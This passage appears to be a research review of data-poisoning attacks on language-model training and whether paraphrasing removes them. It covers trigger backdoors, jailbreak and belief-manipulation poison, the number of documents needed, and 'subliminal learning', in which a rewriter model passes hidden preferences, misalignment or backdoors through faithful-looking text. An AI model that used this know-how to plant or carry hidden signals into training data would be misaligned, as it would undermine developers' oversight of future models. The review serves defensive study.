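The filters did little to single out the poison. They score whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2%. Having a model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't significantly raise the pass rate.

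Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. This estimate generously assumes that the attacker comments on every page in the crawl that has comments. In a larger count of such pages, only 23% had forms open to people without an account, and counting only those would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further. But an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents can tolerate these reductions. Advertisements turned out to be unusable, since none of the more than one million advertising slots in the archived pages held readable advertising text.

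### Four kinds of poison, one rewriter

The four attacks in the rephrasing test come from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024):

- Denial of service: a trigger makes the model produce gibberish.
- Context extraction: a trigger makes the model repeat the text it has just received, which may include confidential instructions.
- Jailbreaking: a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
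- Belief manipulation: the model prefers one product to its rival, or gets a fact wrong, with no trigger at all.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. Three of the four attacks, all except jailbreaking, still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning on clean data. The denial-of-service attack persisted even when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

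Graf and colleagues inserted each kind of poison into 257 to 310 documents that had already passed the filters. They followed Maini and colleagues' method, splitting each document into paragraphs of at most 225 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each paragraph separately in Wikipedia-style English, and the researchers rejoined the results.

| Signal | Documents | Survived | Documents needed per survivor |
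|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% | 86 |
| Trigger followed by verbatim repetition | 310 | 1.0% | 103 |
| Jailbreak: trigger string | 300 | 6.7% | 15 |
| Jailbreak: harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% | 1.4 |
| Claim favouring one company | 300 | 65.3% | 1.5 |
| The same claim, still in question-and-answer format | 300 | 34.3% | 2.9 |

The random characters are vulnerable to paraphrasing because they have no meaning to preserve and aren't high-quality English. The repetition is almost as vulnerable, because an exact copy of a question adds no information. A paraphraser might delete the copy or word it differently from the original.

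Both counts include only documents in which the trigger also survived, which probably explains most of the loss. The trigger was a short, meaningless string of letters that survived in 6.7% of the jailbreak documents, and other trigger strings did no better. If it survived at the same rate in the other two tests, roughly one in six of the documents that kept the trigger also kept the gibberish or the repetition.

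The harmful answers are ordinary, meaningful sentences, and the prompt asked for a paraphrase without mentioning safety. At least 63% of the rephrased jailbreak documents therefore contained a harmful answer and no trigger. Fine-tuning on such documents could make a model generally more compliant, as may have happened in Halloran and Bhatt's experiments. The danger is probably smaller in pre-training data, because the jailbreak that Zhang and colleagues planted faded after clean fine-tuning even though its trigger was intact in the training text.

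### Why a third of the claims disappeared

GPT-4o-mini lost 104 of the 300 claims, and Graf and colleagues don't analyse why. The Wikipedia style is one likely cause. A sentence like "Pilots prefer flying Boeing planes over Airbus" would look out of place in an encyclopaedia, so a rewriter might tone it down or leave it out. The rewriter may also drop the comment as irrelevant, because the page is about something else.

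Rewriters differ a lot in how much they leave out. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, found that a model guided only by a prompt tends to write shorter, summary-like versions of web pages. They used reinforcement learning to train a small rewriter, rewarding it for improving the text while keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. This rewriter preserved 95% of a page's key points and made up to 92% fewer omissions than prompted rewriters.

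A rewriter that keeps more of the web's useful content should also keep more of the attacker's claims, which is a problem for the defender. This rewriter might still remove some comments, because deleting irrelevant material such as advertisements was its second most common edit, after paraphrasing, and a stray comment praising a car brand looks quite like an advertisement.

The claims in the test were also hard to check. Whether Citroën makes more comfortable cars than Renault is partly a matter of taste, so a rewriter has no strong reason to change the claim. Zhang and colleagues also planted plain errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. A rewriter may well correct that error, as Maini and colleagues suspected theirs did with common misconceptions. The 65.3% could be too high for errors that every language model would recognise, and it is weak evidence about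 obscure ones.

### How many more documents the attacker needs

If a share s of the poisoned documents survives rephrasing, an attacker has to plant 1/s times as many documents to end up with the same number as without rephrasing. That is about 1.5 times as many for claims, 15 times for the trigger string and 100 times for verbatim repetition. The figure for verbatim repetition is very rough because it is based on only three surviving documents. The 95% confidence interval for that survival rate is about 0.2% to 2.8%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 35 to 500. For claims, the multiplier is between 1.4 and 1.7.

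How much this matters depends on how many documents the attack needed. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that 100 were not. The 250 figure comes from their denial-of-service attack, though people often quote it as a general threshold for poisoning. Each poisoned document in that attack contained a trigger followed by several hundred random tokens, which is close to the kind of poison that rephrasing removes most effectively. At a survival rate of 1.2%, the attacker would need about 21,000 documents to end up with 250. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor persists after fine-tuning.

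Claims don't seem to have such a threshold. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model believed 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Belief rises gradually and then levels off, so a rewriter that removed a third of the documents might hardly change it. Even an 80% cut, from 500 documents per fact to 100, would lower the rate by only four points.

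The 1/s calculation also assumes that the developer discards the original pages, which is not the usual practice. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained on rewrites alone scored lower than models trained on such a mixture, with 12.32 against 14.30 when the rewrites were tutorials. If the developer rewrites a share r of the poisoned documents and leaves the others alone, the multiplier becomes:

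1 / (1 − r + r × s)

When half of the documents are rewritten, the attacker needs 2.0 times as many documents for verbatim repetition, 1.9 times as many for the trigger string and 1.2 times as many for claims. The hundredfold protection has shrunk to a factor of two. If the corpus contains every page in both its original and its rephrased form, the attacker needs no extra documents.

Dropping the originals would restore the protection against poisoned strings. How much performance this loses depends on the format. With mathematical word problems, Niklaus and colleagues measured 15.20 for rewrites alone and 15.31 for a mixture of rewrites and originals. A developer who cared about poisoning might accept that loss, although dropping the originals would protect much less against false claims if the rewriter kept them.

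### What the poisoned models learned

The models Graf and colleagues trained on brand claims show how the effect changes with model size. For each of three pairs of companies, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company and put 40 of them into the pre-training data. They used the other 20 to test whether a model gave the favourable answer a higher probability than the same answer with the company names swapped. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did, before and after clean fine-tuning (instruction tuning).

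| Parameters | 0.001% poison, pre-trained | 0.1% poison, pre-trained | 0.001% poison, instruction-tuned | 0.1% poison, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the effect on pre-trained models nearly quadrupled with model size. Larger models may learn more readily from rare text, but they were also trained on more poisoned text. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 0.001% dose comes to 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At around 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 poisoned comments for the largest model, with each of the 40 texts appearing about 260 times.

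Another reason not to apply the 250-document figure to comments is that they are much shorter. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The same number of comments would contain roughly 12,500, a fortieth of the smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models, but extrapolating this to much larger models would be risky. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a consistent bias after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the choice of fine-tuning data may matter. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor, with more of the effect surviving clean fine-tuning as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

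None of the models in the table seems to have been trained on rephrased poison. Graf and colleagues describe mixing the original questions and answers into the data and don't mention rewriting them at this stage. They therefore measured how often a claim survives in the rephrased text and, separately, how strongly an unaltered claim affects a model. Nobody has measured how strongly the surviving paraphrases affect a model.

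The effect would probably be similar before instruction tuning. Cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the shift in the largest model only from 19.0 to 18.7 points, so losing a third of the claims should make almost no difference at that dose. Rephrasing would also replace hundreds of identical copies with different wordings, which might help the model apply the claim to new questions. But a softened claim may teach the model less than the original.

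About half of the surviving claims lost their question-and-answer format, which could matter more after instruction tuning because that format resembles a chat. Graf and colleagues trained some models on poison without labels such as "Q" and "A", and these shifted about as much as the others during pre-training. After instruction tuning, the largest of these models showed no effect (−0.3 points), while its labelled counterpart showed an effect of 2.2 points. But there were only 60 test questions, so a gap of two or three points may be noise, and in the smallest model the unlabelled poison had the largest remaining effect. The unlabelled poison also still consisted of a question followed by its answer, so it isn't a good stand-in for continuous prose.

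The test measures which of two answers a model assigns a higher probability, which can be a poor guide to what the model does. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. At the highest dose, the models assigned the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. But when the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often than with models trained on true statements.

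They also found the opposite error. At a lower dose, one small model still ranked the true capital first for some countries, but those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which training on the false claims changed the model's choice from the correct answer to the planted one. A 19-point shift in probability may therefore overstate the change in a model's behaviour, and a 2.6-point shift doesn't prove that the poison is gone.

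### Other rewriters and other prompts

All the survival rates come from one rewriter using one prompt from 2024. The newer formats that Niklaus and colleagues favour could raise or lower these rates. A word problem based on a travel blog has little room for a comment about aircraft, but a list of questions and answers would put a surviving claim in the format that the Wikipedia prompt often removed.

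The size of the rewriter may matter too. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from rewriters with more than about a billion parameters, and small models are cheaper to run. But in a sample of 1,000 word problems written by the model that produced their best training data, only 68% had a complete solution. Such a rewriter might lose more claims than GPT-4o-mini did because it makes more mistakes.

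The survival rate is also uncertain because GPT-4.1 judged whether each claim was still present, and Graf and colleagues don't report checking its verdicts against those of human readers. Suppose it missed 10% of the surviving claims and wrongly detected a claim in 10% of the other documents. The true survival rate would then be 69%, close to the measured 65.3%. A larger limitation is that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the rewriter weakened a claim it kept. For example, "Boeing is the better manufacturer" and "some operators prefer Boeing" might both count as survivors.

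Parts of a claim can also survive separately. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts asserting that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests, often without the inflated number, in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. When the researchers put the correct figure of 24 into the training text but kept the wording about arrests, the models still produced the claim about arrests. A rewriter that corrected the number would have left the misleading story in place, and a judge looking for "183" would have counted the claim as removed.

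## When the paraphrasing model itself carries the bias

In all the cases so far, the poison was in the text before it was paraphrased. A rewriter's own bias can also affect the text, because most sentences have many faithful paraphrases and the bias can influence which one it produces. If each sentence has 100 acceptable wordings, each choice carries about 6.6 bits of information, so 10,000 sentences carry about 66,000 bits that the meaning doesn't determine. A model trained on the text may pick up the bias from these choices, even though every sentence is a faithful paraphrase.

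The earlier argument about noisy channels assumed that a perfect paraphraser chooses among wordings at random. If the choice also depends on a bias B, the reworded text T′ has two sources, the meaning M and the bias:

M → T′ ← B

The paraphrased text may contain information about the bias (I(B; T′) > 0) even when its meaning contains none (I(B; M) = 0). Checking that each paraphrase kept the original meaning therefore can't rule out a signal from the paraphrasing model.

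### Preferences passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from text that doesn't mention the trait. They instructed the teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student's rate of choosing owls as its favourite animal rose by 48 percentage points.

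Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the signal in the data. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. A simplified version uses a student trained to match the teacher's outputs by squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the training inputs. The two models' outputs then differ by JΔ, and one training step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's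 change is:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. The matrix J depends on the weights, so the argument needs two models that start with the same weights.

### Faithful paraphrases that change a preference

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether paraphrases can carry such a signal. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes magnify objects. A GPT-4.1 nano teacher, instructed to love a particular animal, then paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. The researchers also instructed the teacher to paraphrase faithfully and leave out its own views.

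A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each paraphrase for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also discarded any paraphrase containing a word linked to the animal. For dolphins, these words included "sea", "dive" and "fin". They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, which had no instruction about animals. The table shows how often each model named the animal when asked for its favourite, using 50 versions of the question, each asked 200 times.

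| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference between teachers (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 | 12.3 to 25.9 |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 | 5.4 to 16.9 |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 | −1.1 to 8.2 |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 | 0.3 to 4.0 |

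Differences in starting rates partly explain why the effect looks strong for two animals and weak for the other three. Relative to the neutral teacher, the rate for wolves rose by about 60%, much the same as for dolphins and eagles. The rates for owls and elephants rose by less than a third, and the owl result could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, there was no significant effect for dogs or flies.

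The small differences are somewhat doubtful because the confidence intervals reflect variation across the 50 questions, not across repeated training runs. Paraphrases from the neutral teacher also raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points and for elephants by 2.8, so fine-tuning on neutral text can move these rates as much as the elephant and wolf teachers did. The dolphin and eagle results are much too large to explain this way.

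In a further experiment, the sentences were hostile to the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". A teacher instructed to love dolphins paraphrased these sentences, and a student trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 52.5% of the time, compared with 34.4% for a student of the neutral teacher. This difference of 18.1 points is nearly the same as with unrelated sentences. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points, slightly more than with unrelated sentences.

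The hostile sentences had little effect on preferences by themselves, so the hidden signal had little to overcome. When students of the neutral teacher trained on the same sentences, their preference for dolphins and eagles stayed about the same. Each training example contained the original sentence and a request to paraphrase it, so the student was learning to reword an opinion rather than state it as its own. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up put little pressure on preferences in either direction. Training on the hostile sentences as statements of the model's own opinion would be a harder test of the hidden signal.

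### How faithful the paraphrases were

Gisler and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, rescore 4,000 paraphrases for each teacher in the dolphin and eagle experiments. It rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of those the first judge had accepted. Most of the rejected paraphrases were clumsy rather than slanted. One opened with "Sure!" and another mentioned "pill pill organizers".

The researchers found nine paraphrases of hostile sentences that softened or reversed the meaning, seven by the dolphin teacher and two by the eagle teacher. One changed dolphins "competing violently" for mates to dolphins "passionately vying" for them. The dolphin teacher's seven are 0.3% of the accepted sample, and at that rate a training set of 10,000 would contain about 30. That few can matter, since Yan and colleagues got a clear effect from 26 openly slanted answers about Joe Biden in a much larger dataset. But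 these paraphrases can't explain the effect in the first experiment, which was just as large even though no sentence mentioned an animal.

A more serious gap is that both judges read one sentence at a time, so they could miss a slight tendency in word choice across thousands of sentences. Gisler and colleagues did compare word counts, and found "enjoy" eight times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, and "your" 21 times compared with twice. They ran no statistical tests on these counts, and among thousands of words the largest ratios will look impressive even if they arise by chance. Still, a model told to be full of love for an animal might well write slightly warmer prose about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes.

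A warmer tone alone couldn't produce all five results. If the same change of tone raised all five animals' rates, the increases would add up to 38.5 points. Those points would have to come from answers naming other animals, which made up only about 21.5% of answers from the neutral teacher's students. At least some of the signal must therefore be specific to the animal. Training a student on the eagle teacher's paraphrases and measuring its preference for dolphins would test this directly, but Gisler and colleagues don't report doing so. They also had no human readers check the paraphrases, and they tested only one model.

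### A misaligned model as the paraphraser

Paraphrasing can pass on a model's preference for an animal, as well as worse traits. In a December 2025 test, versions of Llama-3.1-8B that each favoured a particular animal reworded answers from the Alpaca instruction dataset, after being told to preserve every fact and add nothing. Student models with the same base model were then trained on 10,000 of the reworded answers. For every animal tested, the students became more likely to choose the paraphrasing model's favourite. The same happened with a dataset of mathematical problems.

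After student models were trained on text paraphrased by a model that earlier fine-tuning had made misaligned, their share of misaligned answers to nine unrelated questions rose from 0.32% to 5.50%. One student, asked how to make money quickly, recommended day-trading with money stolen from family members. The rate rose to 7.09% when the training text was limited to the paraphrases where the misaligned model's most likely next words differed most from the ordinary model's. With 900 test answers, the increase from 5.50% to 7.09% is about 14 answers and could easily be due to chance.

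These figures are weaker evidence than Gisler and colleagues' for a signal that lies purely in the wording. The filter removed answers that a judge scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment, but it didn't check whether the paraphrase was faithful. The misaligned teacher often didn't follow its instructions. For example, its paraphrase of three tips for staying healthy recommended high-calorie food and less sleep. The filter removed that answer, but the ones it kept averaged only about 80, so many may have contained slightly bad advice, and a student could have learned from that content rather than from the wording. There was also no comparison with a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases.

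### One added direction

The theorem about shared weights doesn't quite cover these experiments, because Gisler and colleagues' teacher and student started with identical weights and differed only in the instruction to love an animal. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how an instruction can have the same effect as a difference in weights.

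As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour, such as by making it talk more like a pirate. Blank and colleagues suggest that the instruction "You love cats" works largely like a single steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector by itself.

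They define both vectors as average differences. Let h(s, x) be the original model's activations when it reads the training prompt x after the system prompt s (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), and let h′(s, x) be the student's activations after training. Then:

v_teacher = average over x of [h(cats, x) − h(neutral, x)]

v_student = average over x of [h′(neutral, x) − h(neutral, x)]

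The teacher vector measures how the cat instruction changes the model, and the student vector measures how training changed it. The two grew more similar in direction during training. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed near 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

Similar directions could be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues intervened on the vectors.

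| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the teacher vector enough? | Generate the numbers with the vector added and no cat instruction | Students still learn to prefer cats |
| Is the teacher vector necessary? | Keep the cat instruction but remove the vector while generating | Almost no effect on students |
| Is the student vector enough? | Add it to the original model, with no training | The model prefers cats |
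| Is the student vector necessary? | Restore the original value along that direction in a trained student | More than half of the effect disappears |

They then repeated all four tests on paraphrased data. A Llama-3.1-8B teacher instructed to love tigers paraphrased Alpaca, and two rounds of filtering removed references to tigers. Each vector was again sufficient and necessary. This is the best available evidence that paraphrases and number lists transmit a preference in the same way, though it comes from one animal and one model. The researchers also chose the layer and strength of the intervention separately for each test, which gave them some freedom to find settings that worked. They don't claim that one vector explains everything, and in Qwen2.5-7B, adding the student vector recovered only part of the preference that training had produced.

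A model can learn a vector about cats from a list of numbers because the vector slightly changes the probability of every token, including digits. With no instruction, the original model's average loss on the teacher's numbers was 0.727 per token. Putting the cat instruction back lowered it by 0.141, and adding the teacher vector alone lowered it by 0.045, about a third as much. A student trained to predict the numbers can therefore reduce its loss by learning the vector, which also makes it say "cat" when someone asks about animals.

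Each example shifts the model only slightly toward the bias, but these shifts add up, while random shifts partly cancel out. Over N examples, the total shift toward the bias grows in proportion to N, and the random part grows with √N. If one example's shift toward the bias is a hundredth the size of a typical random shift along the same direction, the two totals are equal after 10,000 examples. Nobody can see the signal in a single paraphrase because it is so small compared with the random variation.

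This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues measured how well a steering vector could produce each of 16 animal preferences, and the results correlated well with what students learned. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, and students didn't learn those preferences. Something similar might explain why a preference for dolphins transferred so much better than one for owls in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, but outsiders can't inspect GPT-4.1 nano's activations to find out.

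### Transfer between different models

In Blank and colleagues' tests, the bias transferred only when the teacher and student were the same model. With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the share of students' answers that named cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. When they trained other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same numbers, that share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Their explanation is that a cat vector affects digits or synonyms in ways peculiar to one set of weights, so learning its own cat vector would not help another model fit the training data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also found signs that meaningless details of the weights matter. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

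The restriction isn't absolute. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used sets of small models that differ in only one respect, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data, and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs that exceeded every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (points) |
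|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Some signal passes between unrelated models, but it is very weak. Transfer can be unreliable even when the teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of the four models tested. Free-form answers to ordinary questions can carry a preference from one model family to another more easily than numbers or strict paraphrases can, probably because the teacher has more control over their content.

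### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments on open models used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both transferred less well at higher and lower ranks. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models under full fine-tuning.

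Subliminal learning would matter much less for large developers if it needed LoRA, because they usually train all the weights in pre-training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the effect's rise and fall with rank to a flaw in the comparison. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, rank 1 transferred the preference best and the effect declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned one.

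The amount of data changed the result for full fine-tuning. With 500,000 different examples, fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference strongly, as did students at every rank tested. Repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times didn't have the same effect. Feng and colleagues think that a student with little data can memorise it, while a student that has to fit many examples, or can change in only a few directions, does better with a simple general solution, such as adding one vector. Penalties that keep a student's weights small also strengthened the transfer.

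Other teams have found the effect without LoRA. Tang and colleagues saw it in a small model under full fine-tuning, using plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought couldn't produce it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated pictures of cats more often than the original model did. LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier to produce with little data, but the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, so calling it an artefact goes too far.

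Feng and colleagues reported each student's results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a developer would normally get. They also tested students with the same default system prompt used in training, so their results don't contradict Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the learned preference can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on output from a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt but in only 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt, well below the original model's 8.9%. Wording that seems irrelevant can therefore trigger the learned preference. A developer might unknowingly remove the effect by changing the system prompt after training, or miss it by testing with the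 wrong prompt.

### The rewriter as a source of poison

An attacker who plants documents on the web controls a tiny share of the training data, and paraphrasing can destroy much of what they plant, but an attacker who controls the paraphrasing model can influence every document it rewrites. It might be enough to change the model's system prompt or to publish a tampered model that others use for paraphrasing. The text survival rate can't measure this attack because the original documents contain no signal to count.

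A biased model can pass on more than a preference for an animal through the text it writes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning transferred a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on computer tasks, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), harmless-looking text from a biased teacher increased social bias in Llama, Mistral and OLMo students. None of these tests used faithful paraphrases, so it is unknown whether a paraphrasing model could pass on a backdoor while keeping each document's meaning.

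The danger depends on how closely the rewriter is related to the model being trained. A model in pre-training starts from random weights, so it normally shares none with the rewriter, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that any transfer would then be weak. But Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens transfer, and no experiment has come close to the 486 billion tokens that Niklaus and colleagues produced by rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues note that the range of content in their rewritten text stays consistent with the source, but this doesn't rule out transfer, since Gisler and colleagues' paraphrases also kept the content of the originals.

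Fine-tuning is more exposed, particularly when developers use a model to reword its own training examples. This is convenient because they already have the model and it writes in the style they want, but it also makes it easiest for the rewriter's traits to pass to the student. Halloran and Bhatt may have unintentionally come close to this, since a Llama model with its refusals removed reworded the data for their two Llama students. Those students might have picked up some of the rewriter's willingness to comply, in addition to learning from the harmful answers left in the data. Rewording the same data with an unrelated model would test this.

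Using a rewriter from another model family should remove most of this risk for faithful paraphrases. Text that a biased model has already reworded could go through a second, unrelated rewriter. If the bias lies only in the wording, a perfect paraphraser would erase it along with any other surface signal. Gisler and colleagues didn't test this second rewriting, or measure the effect when only part of the training text comes from the biased model.

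They recommend recording which model produced each text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) partly support this advice in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They kept a misaligned teacher fixed and varied the text on which it trained its students. The text affected how misaligned the students became, but the teacher determined which kinds of task showed the most misalignment. Testing the rewriter also takes less work than inspecting billions of words of its output. Testing works well for a trait the model shows openly, such as a love of dolphins, but it could easily miss a backdoor.

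## A preference spread over thousands of ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues, comes close to testing whether a second, unrelated rewriter can remove a biased model's signal. A model with a hidden preference wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and a different model reworded every answer. Student models trained on the reworded answers still picked up much of the preference, even when they and the model that wrote the original answers came from different developers.

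The questions came from Alpaca, and the main teacher was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The researchers instructed it to favour one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom), then filtered out answers that referred to the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looks like it was made to teach a model to answer briefly. For example, the answer to a question about converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is "59°".

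Four students fine-tuned on this data each answered about 50 versions of a question such as which country is their favourite. They named the target in 51% of their answers on average, compared with 0.25% for students of a Gemma-3 teacher with no preference. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the average was 37%, partly because its pro-Stalin answers had almost no effect. The strength of the effect also varied between students. In a later test, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%.

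### Rewording every answer

For the paraphrase test, GPT-5.1-mini reworded each of Gemma-3's answers, and the questions stayed the same. As a control, the researchers removed a random 10% of the examples and reworded nothing. The table shows how often two of the students named the target.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, control | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
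| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |
| Mean | 57% | 39% | 60% | 33% |

*Phantom Transfer* calls these reductions marginal, but they amount to about a third for GPT-4.1 and nearly half for GPT-4.1 mini. Paraphrasing also did better than the four filters in the same comparison, the best of which left the preference at an average of 48% across all the students. A developer who needs the preference gone could more fairly call the reductions marginal, because a model still names Catholicism in 44% of its answers when a clean one almost never does.

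The other two students, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, also lost about a third. Paraphrasing reduced the preference in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and target. If it had no effect, a result that lopsided would come up about once in 4,000 tries, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of paraphrasing's effect is less certain. Removing a tenth of the data at random shouldn't strengthen an attack, yet the control runs, which did this, averaged 56%, while the runs on the full data averaged 51%. OLMo-2 named Stalin 2% of the time after training on the full dataset and 35% after training on a random nine-tenths of it. Training runs evidently vary a lot, and the researchers did only one for each combination. Across the four students, paraphrasing removed 36% of the attack's effect when measured from the control and 29% when measured from the full data.

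The same noise probably explains the one case that rose, the United Kingdom with GPT-4.1 mini. Each figure is based on about 50 answers, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of around ten points, and a rise of 16 points isn't remarkable. The run on the full data gave 46%, which also suggests that the control's 36% was low. A second score, which accepts Ireland as well as the United Kingdom, fell from 52% to 40% after paraphrasing, which put it 12 points below the narrower score. That couldn't happen if both scores came from the same answers, so they presumably come from separate sets, and the gap gives an idea of how much such figures can vary.

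GPT-5.1-mini was the only rewriter and made one pass. All the text came from one task, answering Alpaca questions as briefly as possible. A rewriter that restructures text more freely might remove more of the preference. Longer answers would give the rewriter more to change, but would also give the teacher more room to express the preference.

### What the reworded answers still contain

Very short answers leave a rewriter little to change. "Spending exceeds revenue" became "Expenditures exceed revenues". A list of eight data-security measures kept all eight in the same order, with a few words changed or added. Sometimes rewriting only made an answer worse. One question offered four labels to choose from, and the rewriter changed "Possibly false", which looked correct, to "Could be false", which was not one of the four.

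But brevity can't be the whole explanation, because the answers that are hardest to reword, such as dates and sums, carried the least of the preference.

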